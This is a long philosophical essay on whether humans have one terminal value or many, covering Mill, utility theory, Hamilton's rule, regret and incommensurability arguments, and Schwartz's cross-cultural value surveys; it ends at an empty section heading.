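# Do humans have one terminal value or many? Value pluralism and evolutionary explanation

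## What does it mean to have one terminal value, or many?

Value pluralism is the view that several things have value for their own sake, and that these things do not reduce to one another or to some further value. Monism is the view that only one thing has value for its own sake, usually pleasure. The dispute is at least as old as Plato's *Philebus*. As Heathwood recounts in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015), one party in that dialogue holds that pleasure is the good, and Socrates answers that knowledge is. Evolutionary theory is relevant because it explains how humans came to want what they want. Whether it also determines how many things they want depends on what is being counted, since the word "value" can refer to at least four different things.

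A parent whose baby is crying at three in the morning wants to turn on the light, find the bottle and warm the milk. These are instrumental values, because she wants to do these things only for what they lead to. If the baby fell asleep while she was in the kitchen, she would stop wanting to do them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a trip to buy chocolate. Once the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock, there is no reason to drive there, and so no reason to pocket the car keys.

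A terminal value stands at the end of such a chain. The parent wants warm milk because it settles the baby, but if asked why she wants the baby settled, she may have nothing to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) applies the same series of questions to the belief that it is good to help people in need, and concludes that the answers must stop at something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else. It can be hard to tell where the parent's answers stop. She may want the baby's comfort for its own sake, or she may want the noise to end because it distresses her, in which case the baby's comfort is another means. Both may be true, since a person can want something for its own sake and also for its results.

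The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate the value a thing has because of its internal properties from the value it has as an end. Value as an end is the relevant kind for counting what people want.

### Four senses of "value"

The pull the parent feels when the baby first cries is a *drive*, an evolved disposition that moves a person towards or away from something whether or not she approves. She would feel it even if she had decided that evening to let the baby settle alone, and she might well resent it.

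An *ultimate motive* is a desire that does not depend on any further desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains this dependence causally. In practical reasoning, a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. This chain of desires cannot go on forever or run in a circle, so some desires must arise in another way, and those are the ultimate ones. Ultimate desires need not be selfish or kind. Joseph Butler pointed out in the eighteenth century that a vengeful person may want someone else to be harmed, a desire that is neither self-interested nor for that person's well-being.

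An *endorsed value* is one that a person would keep after full and informed reflection. The parent might conclude that she should keep her concern for the child but give up her wish to look like a perfect mother, even though both motivated her to get out of bed.

Finally, a *good* is something that is in fact worth wanting for its own sake, no matter who wants it. Philosophers further divide goods into what is good for someone and what is simply good. Health is good for a villain because it serves his interests, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can still deny that his being healthy is a good thing.

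The number of terminal values a person has can differ from one sense to the next. Suppose that evolution built separate drives for food, warmth, sex, company and the care of infants, and that each works by making its object pleasant to get. A person could then have five drives but only one ultimate motive, pleasure. A person could also have more ultimate motives than drives. Piccinini and Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, count reward-based learning among the mechanisms that produce desires, and note that animals as simple as sea slugs have it. If learning can produce new ultimate desires, as they think, an adult with only a few drives might come to care about a particular garden or football club for its own sake. Reflection may then shorten the list, as when someone thinks about revenge and stops valuing it.

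The number of things people endorse also doesn't determine the number of goods. A monist about the good, such as the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, can grant that people want many things for their own sake and still hold that all but one are worth having only as means. Conversely, a creature might want only pleasure even if friendship were also good, and it would then be missing something. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, describes a possible intermediate position in which human values are many and irreducible but the morally relevant ones form a small, tractable subset.

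### Monism and two levels of pluralism

In each of the four senses, monism is the claim that there is one terminal value, and pluralism is the claim that there are several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. On *foundational* pluralism, there are several values at the most basic level and nothing subsumes them. On *non-foundational* pluralism, there are several values at the level of choice, but one more fundamental value beneath them. A utilitarian who urges people to pursue friendship, knowledge and freedom, but explains the worth of each by the pleasure it brings, is a pluralist only in the non-foundational sense. Hardly anyone rejects non-foundational pluralism, so the debate is about whether foundational pluralism is true.

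One useful test, which Heathwood takes from the philosopher William Frankena, is to ask which things are good and then ask separately what makes them good. A perfectionist, who thinks a good life consists in developing distinctively human excellences, may list many excellences. He is still not a pluralist, because he thinks each one is good for the same reason, that it is a human excellence. A pluralist thinks health is good simply because it is health, and knowledge is good simply because it is knowledge. The same test applies to motives. To learn how many ultimate motives the parent has, we have to find out why she wants each thing, not just list what she wants.

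Specialists count values in different ways. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that personal affection and the appreciation of beauty are the greatest goods, and that all good things share a single, unanalysable property of goodness. Heathwood lists him as a pluralist, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as a foundational monist. The two labels are compatible because Heathwood counts the kinds of thing that are good and the encyclopedia counts properties of goodness. (Judith Jarvis Thomson rejects the shared property. She argues that a book can be good to read or good for teaching, but that nobody could make sense of the claim that it is just plain good.) Heathwood's count is more natural for the question of what humans value. Someone who cares about friendship and beauty, each for its own sake, has two terminal values, whether or not the two share a single property of goodness.

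Some theories that claim to have one value actually have several. If "well-being" is shorthand for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, then a theory on which well-being is the only value has three values. "Pleasure" may raise the same problem, because people use the word for both the enjoyment of a hot bath and the enjoyment of a proof, which may be different things. A monist therefore has to show that the word for the favoured value refers to a single thing.

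John Stuart Mill is the standard example of a writer who can be read as holding either that there is one terminal value or that there are many. In *Utilitarianism* (1863) he states that pleasure and freedom from pain "are the only things desirable as ends", which is monism about the good. A few paragraphs later he writes that pleasures differ in quality as well as in quantity. He ranks the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination higher than those of mere sensation, by which he means that people who know both would not give up the higher kind for any quantity of the lower, even if the higher kind brought them more discontent. To decide which of two pleasures is higher, he asks which one people who have experienced both prefer, setting aside any feeling of moral obligation.

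Whether Mill has one basic value or several depends on what these experienced judges are doing. If they detect a superiority that exists independently of their preference, then higher and lower pleasures have different kinds of worth and Mill has at least two basic values. Amartya Sen reads him this way, treating Mill's utility as a vector (a set of separate quantities) and Bentham's as a single sum. If instead the judges' preference makes a pleasure more valuable, then only one property confers value, being preferred by competent judges, and many things have it. Mill's own comparison with pain somewhat favours the first reading. He remarks that the only way to find out which of two pains is more acute is also to ask people who have felt both, and it would be odd to think that their answer makes the pain acute. But he never says outright what role he gives the judges, and the text is compatible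 with either reading. Replying that both kinds are pleasure does not settle the question, since the dispute is about whether pleasure is one value or two.

### One is not the same as simple

A separate claim often travels with pluralism. "Complexity of value" is the thesis that human values cannot be compressed into one or a few simple rules. It comes from discussions of how one might specify goals for an AI, and its measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output:

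$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *x* is the thing to describe, *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length and *U* is the computer that runs it. The formula does not count values. A creature that wanted only warmth, sugar and darkness, each for its own sake, would have three terminal values and a very short description, while a single value may take a very long one. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a page that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, uses the example of someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a literal-minded machine. The machine first proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. When the explainer rejects this, it proposes a person in a perfect simulation. When the explainer says that the relationships have to be real, it asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers did not contain, so the specification becomes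 very long even though it still describes one value.

The LessWrong page conflates the number of human values with the length of their description. It argues that values are complex because a well-known list compiled by Frankena has more than one item and because many of the items seem to have no short definition, but only the second reason is strong evidence of complexity. The page also argues that few long strings can be compressed, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. It says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can compress to 990 bytes, though the fraction is nearer 1 in 2<sup>80</sup>, since ten bytes are eighty bits. This gives only a weak reason to distrust neat formulas for human value, because human values are not a string picked at random. They came out of a physical process, and Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly simple program might in principle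 locate them by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. He sets that program aside because it would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings. So the thesis, as he defends it, covers only descriptions that somebody could acceptably use, which is a narrower claim than its formulation suggests.

Complex values also need not produce complex outcomes. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai (2010) imagines an alien with every human value plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter arranged for nothing but pleasure. While that wish is out of reach, he behaves much like anyone else. If he gains the power to fulfil it, the result is monotonous, even though his values are as numerous and complex as before. A commenter on the post added that complexity fits well with the view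 that value depends on what humans are like, since value can then inherit human complexity, whereas people who think value is independent of us tend to expect it to be simple. The thesis that value is complex may therefore be much more plausible about what people want or endorse than about what is good.

### What selection explains and what people want

Natural selection needs only a few ingredients. Organisms vary, some of the variation passes to offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over generations the traits of those that leave more become common. An organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of descendants it can expect to have. *Inclusive* fitness widens the measure to take in relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes: to the organism's own reproduction it adds the effects of the organism's behaviour on the reproduction of its kin, weighted by how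 closely related they are. The weight is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. In the form that the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the idea in 1964, selection favours a gene for helping a relative when

$$rb > c$$

where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper, both in expected offspring. Helping a sister to raise three extra children at the cost of one's own next child passes the test, since half of three is more than one.

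An evolutionary explanation accounts for why a behaviour exists, rather than how it works. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, call explanations of why a behaviour exists "ultimate" and explanations of how it works "proximate", and hold that a proper understanding of behaviour requires both. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" because biologists use it for both historical causes and adaptive function. The term can also be confused with an ultimate motive, so "evolutionary cause" is safer when motives are also under discussion. When a parent gets up for a crying infant, her motive is whatever she wants at that moment. The evolutionary cause is that ancestors who responded to crying infants left more surviving children than those who did not.

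Selection favours genes that spread, but it doesn't follow that people want to spread their genes, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The first is about which variants became common in past populations, while the second is about what people desire. Selection acts on oaks and bacteria, which want nothing, and it acted on human parents for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a gene.

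The chocolate test also applies here. If the parent wanted above all to spread her genes, and comforted the baby as a means to that, she should lose interest in its crying once she learned that the hospital had sent her home with the wrong child, much as the earthquake ended the interest in the car keys. If she kept getting up, that would show that her desire to comfort the baby did not depend on believing it was hers. The test is rough, since a habit can continue after the reason for it is gone. Some people clearly do want descendants, but we can't infer that from the theory of selection. One hypothesis about why selection did not give everyone this desire is that it produced many separate drives instead of a single goal.

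Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue that natural selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. A parent with that desire would be a psychological altruist, because she wants another's good for its own sake. She would typically not be a biological altruist, because biological altruism requires an organism to lower its own fitness while raising another's, and parents who help their children usually raise their own fitness. Selection could also have produced a parent who cannot bear the sound of crying and gets up to make it stop. Both parents would go to the cot, so the fact that doing so left more surviving children does not by itself show which kind of parent our ancestors were.

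## Are values still many if they can be traded off against one another?

People often give up some of one thing they value for more of another, as when a parent misses a friend's birthday to stay home with a sick baby. Most could say roughly how much of one they would exchange for the other. Economists worked out long ago the conditions under which a single number can describe a person's trade-offs, and having a single value is not one of them. Some monists do take trade-offs as evidence for a single value. They argue that if a person can weigh friendship against knowledge, the two must have something in common for her to weigh, and that this common thing is what she really values.

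### What a utility function describes

A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that a person prefers the option with the higher number and is indifferent between options with equal numbers. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that such a function exists, for options made up of amounts of different goods, if the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Complete means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she also prefers *a* to *c*. Continuous means that if she prefers *a* to *b*, she still does after any small enough changes to both. None of these conditions concerns how many things she wants or why she wants them.

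Debreu's numbers record only the order of her preferences. If *U* works, so does *U*³, and it makes no sense to ask how much more utility one option has than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already obtained more informative numbers in the 1940s by considering gambles. They too assumed completeness and transitivity. Their version of continuity is that if she ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, some gamble between *a* and *c* is worth exactly as much to her as *b*. They also assumed independence: if she prefers *a* to *b*, then putting *a* in the place of *b* in any gamble gives her a gamble she likes better. For a person like this there is a function that values every gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

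$$U(a \text{ with probability } p,\ \text{otherwise } c) = p\,U(a) + (1-p)\,U(c)$$

We find the numbers by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. If she is indifferent between a week's holiday for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and the 1 are as arbitrary as the zero of the Celsius scale, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome has "twice as much" utility as another. An option has a high number because she prefers it, not the other way round, so utility isn't a substance that she is trying to collect.

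Take a person who cares about friendship (*F*) and knowledge (*K*), each for its own sake, and whose preferences fit this function:

$$U = 2\sqrt{F} + \sqrt{K}$$

Nine units of friendship and four of knowledge score 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. Four units of friendship and sixteen of knowledge score 2 × 2 + 4 = 8, so she is indifferent between the two. But if she takes the first option she goes without twelve units of knowledge, and if she takes the second she goes without five units of friendship. Her rate of exchange also depends on what she already has. One extra unit of friendship is worth, at the margin, this many units of knowledge:

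$$\frac{\partial U/\partial F}{\partial U/\partial K} = \frac{2\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{F}}$$

The rate is about 1.3 at (9, 4) and 4 at (4, 16), where friends are scarce and knowledge is plentiful. She doesn't need to drop either value when the two conflict, because the rate determines what she should do.

Now compare someone with £900 in a current account and £400 in savings. If she moves £500 into savings, she gives up nothing (interest aside). She wants the pounds in either account only for what they will buy.

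The formula doesn't show which of these cases we are looking at. Imagine a hedonist who wants friendship and knowledge only for the pleasure they bring, and who gets 2√*F* units of pleasure from friendship and √*K* from knowledge. She ranks every combination exactly as the first woman does, so they have the same utility function, though the first woman has two ultimate motives and the hedonist has one. The curve in the function doesn't distinguish them either, since a pluralist could trade two things at a fixed rate and a hedonist can get less pleasure from each additional unit of either. To tell the two women apart, we would have to offer them something the formula leaves out, such as a friendship that brings no pleasure.

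### Preferences that no single number fits

Some preferences break the conditions, and pluralists often suspect that real values behave this way. Suppose someone puts friendship strictly first. She takes whichever option has more friendship, however slight the difference, and considers knowledge only to break ties. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because it works like alphabetical order:

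$$(F,K) \succ (F',K') \iff F > F' \ \text{ or } \ (F = F' \text{ and } K > K')$$

She prefers (4.01, 0) to (4, 16), and would still prefer the first option if its advantage in friendship were a millionth of a unit. With no advantage in friendship, she prefers the second option. This sudden reversal violates continuity.

No utility function can represent her preferences if friendship varies continuously. If one could, then at each level of friendship the option with one unit of knowledge would score higher than the option with none, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps at different levels couldn't overlap, because any option with more friendship must score higher than any option with less. Every gap would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each level would need its own fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions. If friendship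 came in whole units and knowledge in whole units up to 99, 100*F* + *K* would rank everything correctly.

It is natural to describe this woman with two separate numbers, but few people are much like her. If she extends her rule to gambles by putting expected friendship first, she would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a little friendship, no matter how much she could learn in return.

Completeness can fail too. Suppose a person's preferences fit *w*√*F* + √*K*, but she can't narrow the weight *w* beyond a range of 1.5 to 2.5, and she prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. At 1.5, (9, 4) scores 6.5 and (4, 16) scores 7. At 2.5, the scores are 9.5 and 9. So she prefers neither. She isn't indifferent either, because then a small improvement to one option would make her prefer it. If we raise the first option to (9, 5), it scores about 6.7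 against 7 at the low weight and about 9.7 against 9 at the high one, so she still can't rank them. Her preferences are represented by the family of functions with weights in that range, not by any single function in it.

So a utility function rules out options that a person cannot rank, and strict priority between values that come in continuous amounts. A person with a utility function can still have more than one value, as the woman who scores both her options at 8 has two values.

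### Regret after the right choice

Philosophers' arguments for pluralism are mostly about goods, not motives. One of the best known starts from regret. Heathwood takes an example from Michael Stocker, in which you must choose between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Suppose the beach would be very pleasant and the discussion would add only modestly to your understanding, so that your day goes better if you choose the beach. You may still reasonably regret missing the philosophy. By contrast, if you choose a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, it would be silly to regret missing the medium. Stocker and Bernard Williams concluded that rational regret of the first kind requires plural values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their argument as a challenge to explain how anyone could regret having chosen more of the same thing.

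Hurka (1996) argues that you can regret a forgone good even if it is of the same kind as the good you chose, as long as it is a different instance. Suppose you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another, and you rightly choose the ten. Even if pleasure is the only good, you can regret that the second person got none. Hurka makes the same point about a greater pleasure now and a lesser one at another time, and about pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. You can regret the rejected good only if the chosen one doesn't contain it. Hooker (1996), commenting on Hurka's article, gives the example of giving someone pleasures X and Y together when you could have given him X alone. There is nothing to regret, since he got X anyway, and the same is true of the milkshakes.

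This rests on what Hurka calls the proportionality view, that our attitudes to goods should be proportionate to how good they are. If two goods don't yet exist, you should want the greater one more, but want the lesser one too. If both exist, you should be pleased about both. Nobody thinks you have to regard the lesser good as a different kind of thing in order to want it or enjoy it, and Hurka sees no reason why regret should be an exception.

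Johnson (1996) objects that a monist can't explain why it should matter who went without. If only the total counts, the five missing units are no loss once ten others exist. If they matter because the second person deserved them, then justice is a value as well as pleasure, and if they matter because he is a friend, then friendship is too. Stocker (1996) similarly thinks that each person matters separately, while mere locations do not. On his view, it would be irrational to regret seeing a film at one cinema rather than another if the enjoyment was the same, but a father could rationally regret giving nearly all his free time to a sick child and little to the child's brother. Stocker adds that a theory can be pluralist in how it gets from goods to right action. If it gives extra weight to pleasure when it belongs to one's own child, it has a second value, even if pleasure is officially its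 only one.

Stocker is right about the hidden weights, but Hurka was not relying on them. Hurka counts a theory as monistic if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good. His hedonist meets that standard, since she regrets the second person's missing pleasure simply because it would have been pleasure. If we call her a pluralist just because she has regrets, the claim that regret requires pluralism becomes true by definition. Johnson himself notices that the argument may prove too much. A scholar who has written the best paper she could may still regret the other paper she might have written, and it would be odd to conclude that each paper has its own kind of goodness.

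Philosophers also disagree about what one regrets. According to Hurka, McIntyre (1996) objects that if you regret losing an outcome because it would have been better *for someone*, you are judging it on only part of the evidence. Hurka answers that a pluralist who regrets losing an outcome because it would have been better *as regards knowledge* is doing the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a different objection to Hurka: his monist can regret the lost pleasure but cannot regard it as a moral loss, since her theory gives no moral importance to whose pleasure it was. This does limit what the monist can say, though she will answer that the regret is real even if it isn't moral.

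David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum make the related argument that only plural values explain weakness of will, in which someone knowingly picks the worse option. Even Stocker rejects this argument, because people can be drawn to something without valuing it. A hedonist can know that one evening would be more pleasant and still be drawn to another because it is unusual.

### Amounts that never add up

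Pluralists also point to discontinuities, where no amount of one good can outweigh enough of another. James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that well-informed people would not trade a certain stretch of life at its richest for even an endless stretch of a very poor one. If both lives contained the same sort of value, it is hard to see why enough of the poor life would not outweigh the rich one.

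Monists answer by appealing to diminishing marginal value. Each doughnut adds less pleasure than the one before, so the total may approach a ceiling. If *n* doughnuts are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), any number of them is worth less than 1, and a friendship worth 2 outweighs them all, even though both are measured on the same scale. This is weaker than lexicographic priority, because a tiny amount of friendship could still lose to a dozen doughnuts, but Griffin did not have such tiny amounts in mind.

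A pluralist can reply that he may want some amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even when the second does not become less enjoyable with repetition. The encyclopedia's possible example is Johnny Cash, whose tenth song can be as enjoyable as the first. A monist then has to say that the pleasure comes to count for less, though it feels just as good. That is possible, but if she says it about every awkward case, she is adjusting her measure of value to fit whatever people prefer. The evidence for such discontinuities in value is not strong either, since it consists mainly of our reactions to quantities that nobody has experienced.

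Ruth Chang gives another case that simple addition can't handle. Adding pleasure to a life may make it unbalanced and so fail to improve it. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance must then be one of the things that make a life good. If they are right, the case is not an objection to adding up values, but it does add balance to the list of values.

### Comparing without a common unit

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*), two of which matter here. Goods are incommensurable if there is no common unit by which to compare them precisely. They are incomparable if no comparison holds at all, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Two poems may have no common unit of merit even though one is plainly better.

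Some pluralists argue that goods of different kinds are incomparable. If you had some enjoyment and gained some understanding yesterday, it seems to make no sense to ask which you had more of. Heathwood likens this to asking whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. But even if we can't compare the amounts, we may still be able to compare their *value*. It is surely better to understand Einstein's theory of relativity than to enjoy one lick of a lollipop. If enjoyment and understanding are comparable in this case, a difference in kind can't be what makes them incomparable in others.

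Heathwood also suggests that a monist could accept incomparability. Franz Brentano thought it absurd to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied 127 times, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. A hedonist who agreed might hold that cigar pleasures improve a life in one way and symphony pleasures in another, and that these can't be compared. She would still be a monist about what makes things good, since each experience would be good because it was pleasant. Heathwood only sketches this position, and he adds that Brentano's example may show no more than that the pleasures lack a precise ratio, since one could be stronger than another without being an exact number of times stronger. Still, the sketch shows that having only one value doesn't clearly rule out incomparability. Since incomparability also doesn't follow from there being many values, the supposed link between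 incomparability and pluralism fails.

Monists argue that we can choose rationally between two goods only if both provide some further value. Williams called this assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". People buying a house weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other, or both as forms of a third thing. Griffin claims that there can be a single scale without a single value, because "quantitative differences are defined on qualitative ones". On his account, we first rank things by what they are like, and the ranking then gives us the quantities. Debreu's theorem shows that deriving quantities from a ranking is coherent, but it can't show that anyone's ranking is justified, which is what monists want to know.

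Chang argues that we compare goods with respect to a "covering value" that has them as parts. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between a very original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. Originality and knowledge of history are both parts of philosophical talent, and the first candidate is the better choice because she has more of that talent overall. Most covering values have no name. We don't have a word for the value that justice and mercy both contribute to, but Chang thinks we rely on such a value whenever we weigh them against each other.

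A covering value need not be the monist's single value, and the notion of *grounding* helps to show why. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as a glass is fragile in virtue of its molecular structure. Grounding runs in one direction only, and nothing grounds itself. We can call a value fundamental if no other value grounds it, though facts of another sort, such as facts about human nature, might. Pluralism requires several fundamental values.

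In the hiring case, the candidate's originality makes her talented, not the reverse. Talent, the covering value, therefore depends on the values it helps us compare and is less fundamental than they are. If we ask why the department should look for philosophical rather than musical talent, the answer may appeal to a wider value, such as what is best overall. But that value would depend on talent and the other values in the same way. Even if one all-inclusive standard covered every value, it would still depend on many more fundamental values.

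The same notion helps a monist who, like Mill, wants pleasures to differ in quality. A figure is a square because it is a rectangle and has equal sides. Likewise, the pleasure of finishing a life's work may be a state that is pleasant and also has a certain further feel. Being pleasant would then be more basic than being that particular pleasure, so pleasures could differ in quality while sharing one underlying value.

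The pluralist's half of this seems to me stronger than the monist's. It rests on an imperfect analogy, since a hiring committee has a job description and someone choosing between liberty and equality has none. It also leaves open how a covering value fixes the weights of its parts, which Chang argues the parts and the circumstances can't do alone. But the pluralist needs only one clear case to show that comparison is possible without a deeper value. The monist has to explain why the further feel of a pleasure affects how much the pleasure is worth. Heathwood classes hedonism as monism on the ground that being a pleasure of *taste* does no more to make a pleasure good than happening on a Tuesday does. If the difference between taste and achievement does affect a pleasure's worth, it starts to look like a second thing that makes pleasures good. A monist can reply that the nature of pleasure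 itself will explain the ranking, but she then has to give an account of pleasure from which the ranking follows.

### One value or one word

We can always find a single word for several values. Stocker calls the results "spurious monisms", and points out that any collection of items falls under some category, if only the category of things. Heathwood makes the same point with the kind "being an instance of either pleasure or knowledge". Someone who valued both pleasure and knowledge could claim to value only this kind. But if she enjoys a coffee, it is good because it is pleasant, and "or knowledge" does not help explain why. When "well-being" is shorthand for a list of values, it too is a single value in name only.

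"Getting what one wants" is a more serious candidate for a single value, because it isn't just a name for a list of goods. On this view, a hot bath, a doughnut and a theorem are each good for a person only because she wants them. But people want some things by mistake, and some things that harm them, so defenders usually count only informed desires. Griffin saw the danger that once we ask what an informed person would notice about the bath or the theorem, we begin to explain their value by their features rather than by the fact that she wants them. The view also concerns what is good for a person and explains little about her motives, since she can want a bath without also wanting her desires to be satisfied.

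A real single value would have to explain something. Critics can complain that pluralists' lists look arbitrary. If the goods are accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and close relationships, why those five? A monist who answers "because each is pleasant" gives an informative answer, provided we can tell what is pleasant without consulting the list. But she must then explain why pleasure is the only value, and Heathwood doubts that this is any easier. Chang also notes that a simpler value explains less of our experience of choice, while adding structure to it brings the monist closer to pluralism.

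To tell apart the two women with the same utility function, we would have to vary friendship and knowledge while keeping pleasure fixed. If pleasure is the hedonist's only ultimate motive, she will be indifferent between a life with friends and an equally pleasant life without them, and the first woman will not be. W. D. Ross used a similar comparison to argue about what is good. He imagined two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones, and thought the first was obviously better. To test motives this way, we need some measure of pleasure other than the person's choices. If we infer that a woman expected more pleasure from her friends because she chose them, no choice she makes could count against hedonism, and "pleasure" would just mean whatever she prefers.

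## How many values do studies of people find?

In *Ethics*, Frankena gives an eighteen-line list of things that may be valuable for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, power, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. He collected candidates that philosophers such as Plato, Sidgwick, Moore and Ross had considered when they asked what it is rational to desire for itself, apart from its consequences. LessWrong introduces it as a list of what "many cultures and people seem to value", but Frankena did not survey any cultures, and what philosophers have thought might be good may differ from what most people want.

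The list doesn't show how many goods there are either. Frankena notes that its items overlap and that others could be added. Philosophers who considered such candidates reached different numbers. Nicolai Hartmann kept everything on the list, while Plato ended up with five ingredients of a good life. Frankena traced most of the items to two factors, satisfaction and excellence. On his view, gymnastics is good partly because people enjoy it and partly because it takes skill, and nothing is good in itself unless someone finds it satisfying. But he also thought that contentment and beatitude are different kinds of satisfaction with no common measure, so his account may include more than two factors.

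### Asking people what guides their lives

Psychologists have tried to count values by asking people about them. Shalom Schwartz defines a basic value as a goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. In his original 1992 study, students and teachers in 20 countries rated 56 such goals on a scale from −1 to 7. His theory sorts them into ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to us) and universalism (care for everyone and for nature).

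Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, in which neighbouring values tend to go together and distant ones tend to conflict. Someone who defies an order acts on self-direction, and perhaps on stimulation, but against conformity. He and his co-authors have compared this circle to the circle of colours, which shade into one another. In 1992 he called his own way of dividing the circle "arbitrary". He claimed to have found the order of the values, and on his own account the number ten is a convenience.

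*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into nineteen values. For example, it split security into personal and societal security and made humility a separate value. The study had 6,059 participants in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them students. Each read 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and rated how similar they were to the person described.

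With all 57 items, the nineteen-value model failed one of the usual tests of fit. The researchers dropped nine items and moved another to a different value. The model then passed for participants who answered on a six-point scale, but narrowly failed for those who used an eleven-point scale. Schwartz and Cieciuch later studied a much larger sample of 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They could reliably measure fifteen of the nineteen values in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most.

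Schwartz and his colleagues say researchers can use nineteen values, ten, four or even two (growth and self-protection), depending on their purpose. A finer division can be useful. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared more about the stability of society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict this opinion. That is a reason to measure the two kinds of security separately, but it doesn't show that anyone wants both for their own sake.

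### What a factor is

Schwartz and his colleagues relied partly on factor analysis, which looks for ratings that vary together from one person to another. It explains the pattern by supposing that each rating depends on a hidden quantity, the factor, plus something peculiar to that item:

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a person's rating of item *i*, *f* is her level on the factor, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the part that the factor doesn't explain, and λ<sub>i</sub>, the *loading*, measures how closely the item follows the factor. If we put all the quantities on a standard scale, two items with the same factor and nothing else in common should have a correlation of

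$$\text{corr}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

In the 2012 data, two of the items about protecting nature had loadings of about 0.72 and 0.74, so their shared factor accounts for a correlation of about 0.54 between them. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, so they decided in advance which items belonged to which factor, then checked how well the model's implied correlations matched the real ones. They also used multidimensional scaling, which places highly correlated items close together on a map, and then drew the borders on the map themselves.

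Neither method shows why people want what they want. For example, one of the nineteen values is control of material resources, which is largely wealth. The items about it form a factor because people who agree with one tend to agree with the other, but they may all want money only for what it buys.

Factor analysis can also find fewer factors than people have terminal values. Suppose everyone dreads agony for its own sake and to exactly the same degree. Ratings of how important it is to avoid agony would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything, and factor analysis would find no factor for one of the strongest motives people have. If people who care more about their friends also tend to care more about their families, the two concerns may form one factor, even though nobody cares about their friends as a means to their family.

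The results are also compatible with psychological hedonism, even though "hedonism" is only one of Schwartz's nineteen values. The questionnaire measures how much people care about tradition or nature, but not why they care. Like a utility function, it therefore can't show whether someone ultimately wants only pleasure.

The number of factors depends heavily on what the researchers ask. The researchers who measured nineteen values used three items for each, 57 in all, because their analysis needed at least three per value. *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 21-item scale that the European Social Survey used in its first eleven rounds to measure Schwartz's values. Twenty-one items are too few to give nineteen values even two each. The number also depends on how finely researchers divide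 the values. *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data*, a 2013 study of 7,352 people in 13 countries, reanalyzed answers to a 40-item questionnaire that psychologists had designed to measure ten values, and found several narrower values in the same answers.

Health is on Frankena's list and is an unsurprising thing to want, but it is not among the nineteen values that Schwartz and his colleagues identify. The theory had placed it under security, yet in 45% of 255 earlier samples the health item fell in a region of the map far from security. Schwartz and his colleagues suggest that health may be a further value whose meaning varies between cultures. Something can be important to people everywhere and still be left out of the nineteen if it doesn't group with the same items everywhere.

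### Counting the problems our ancestors faced

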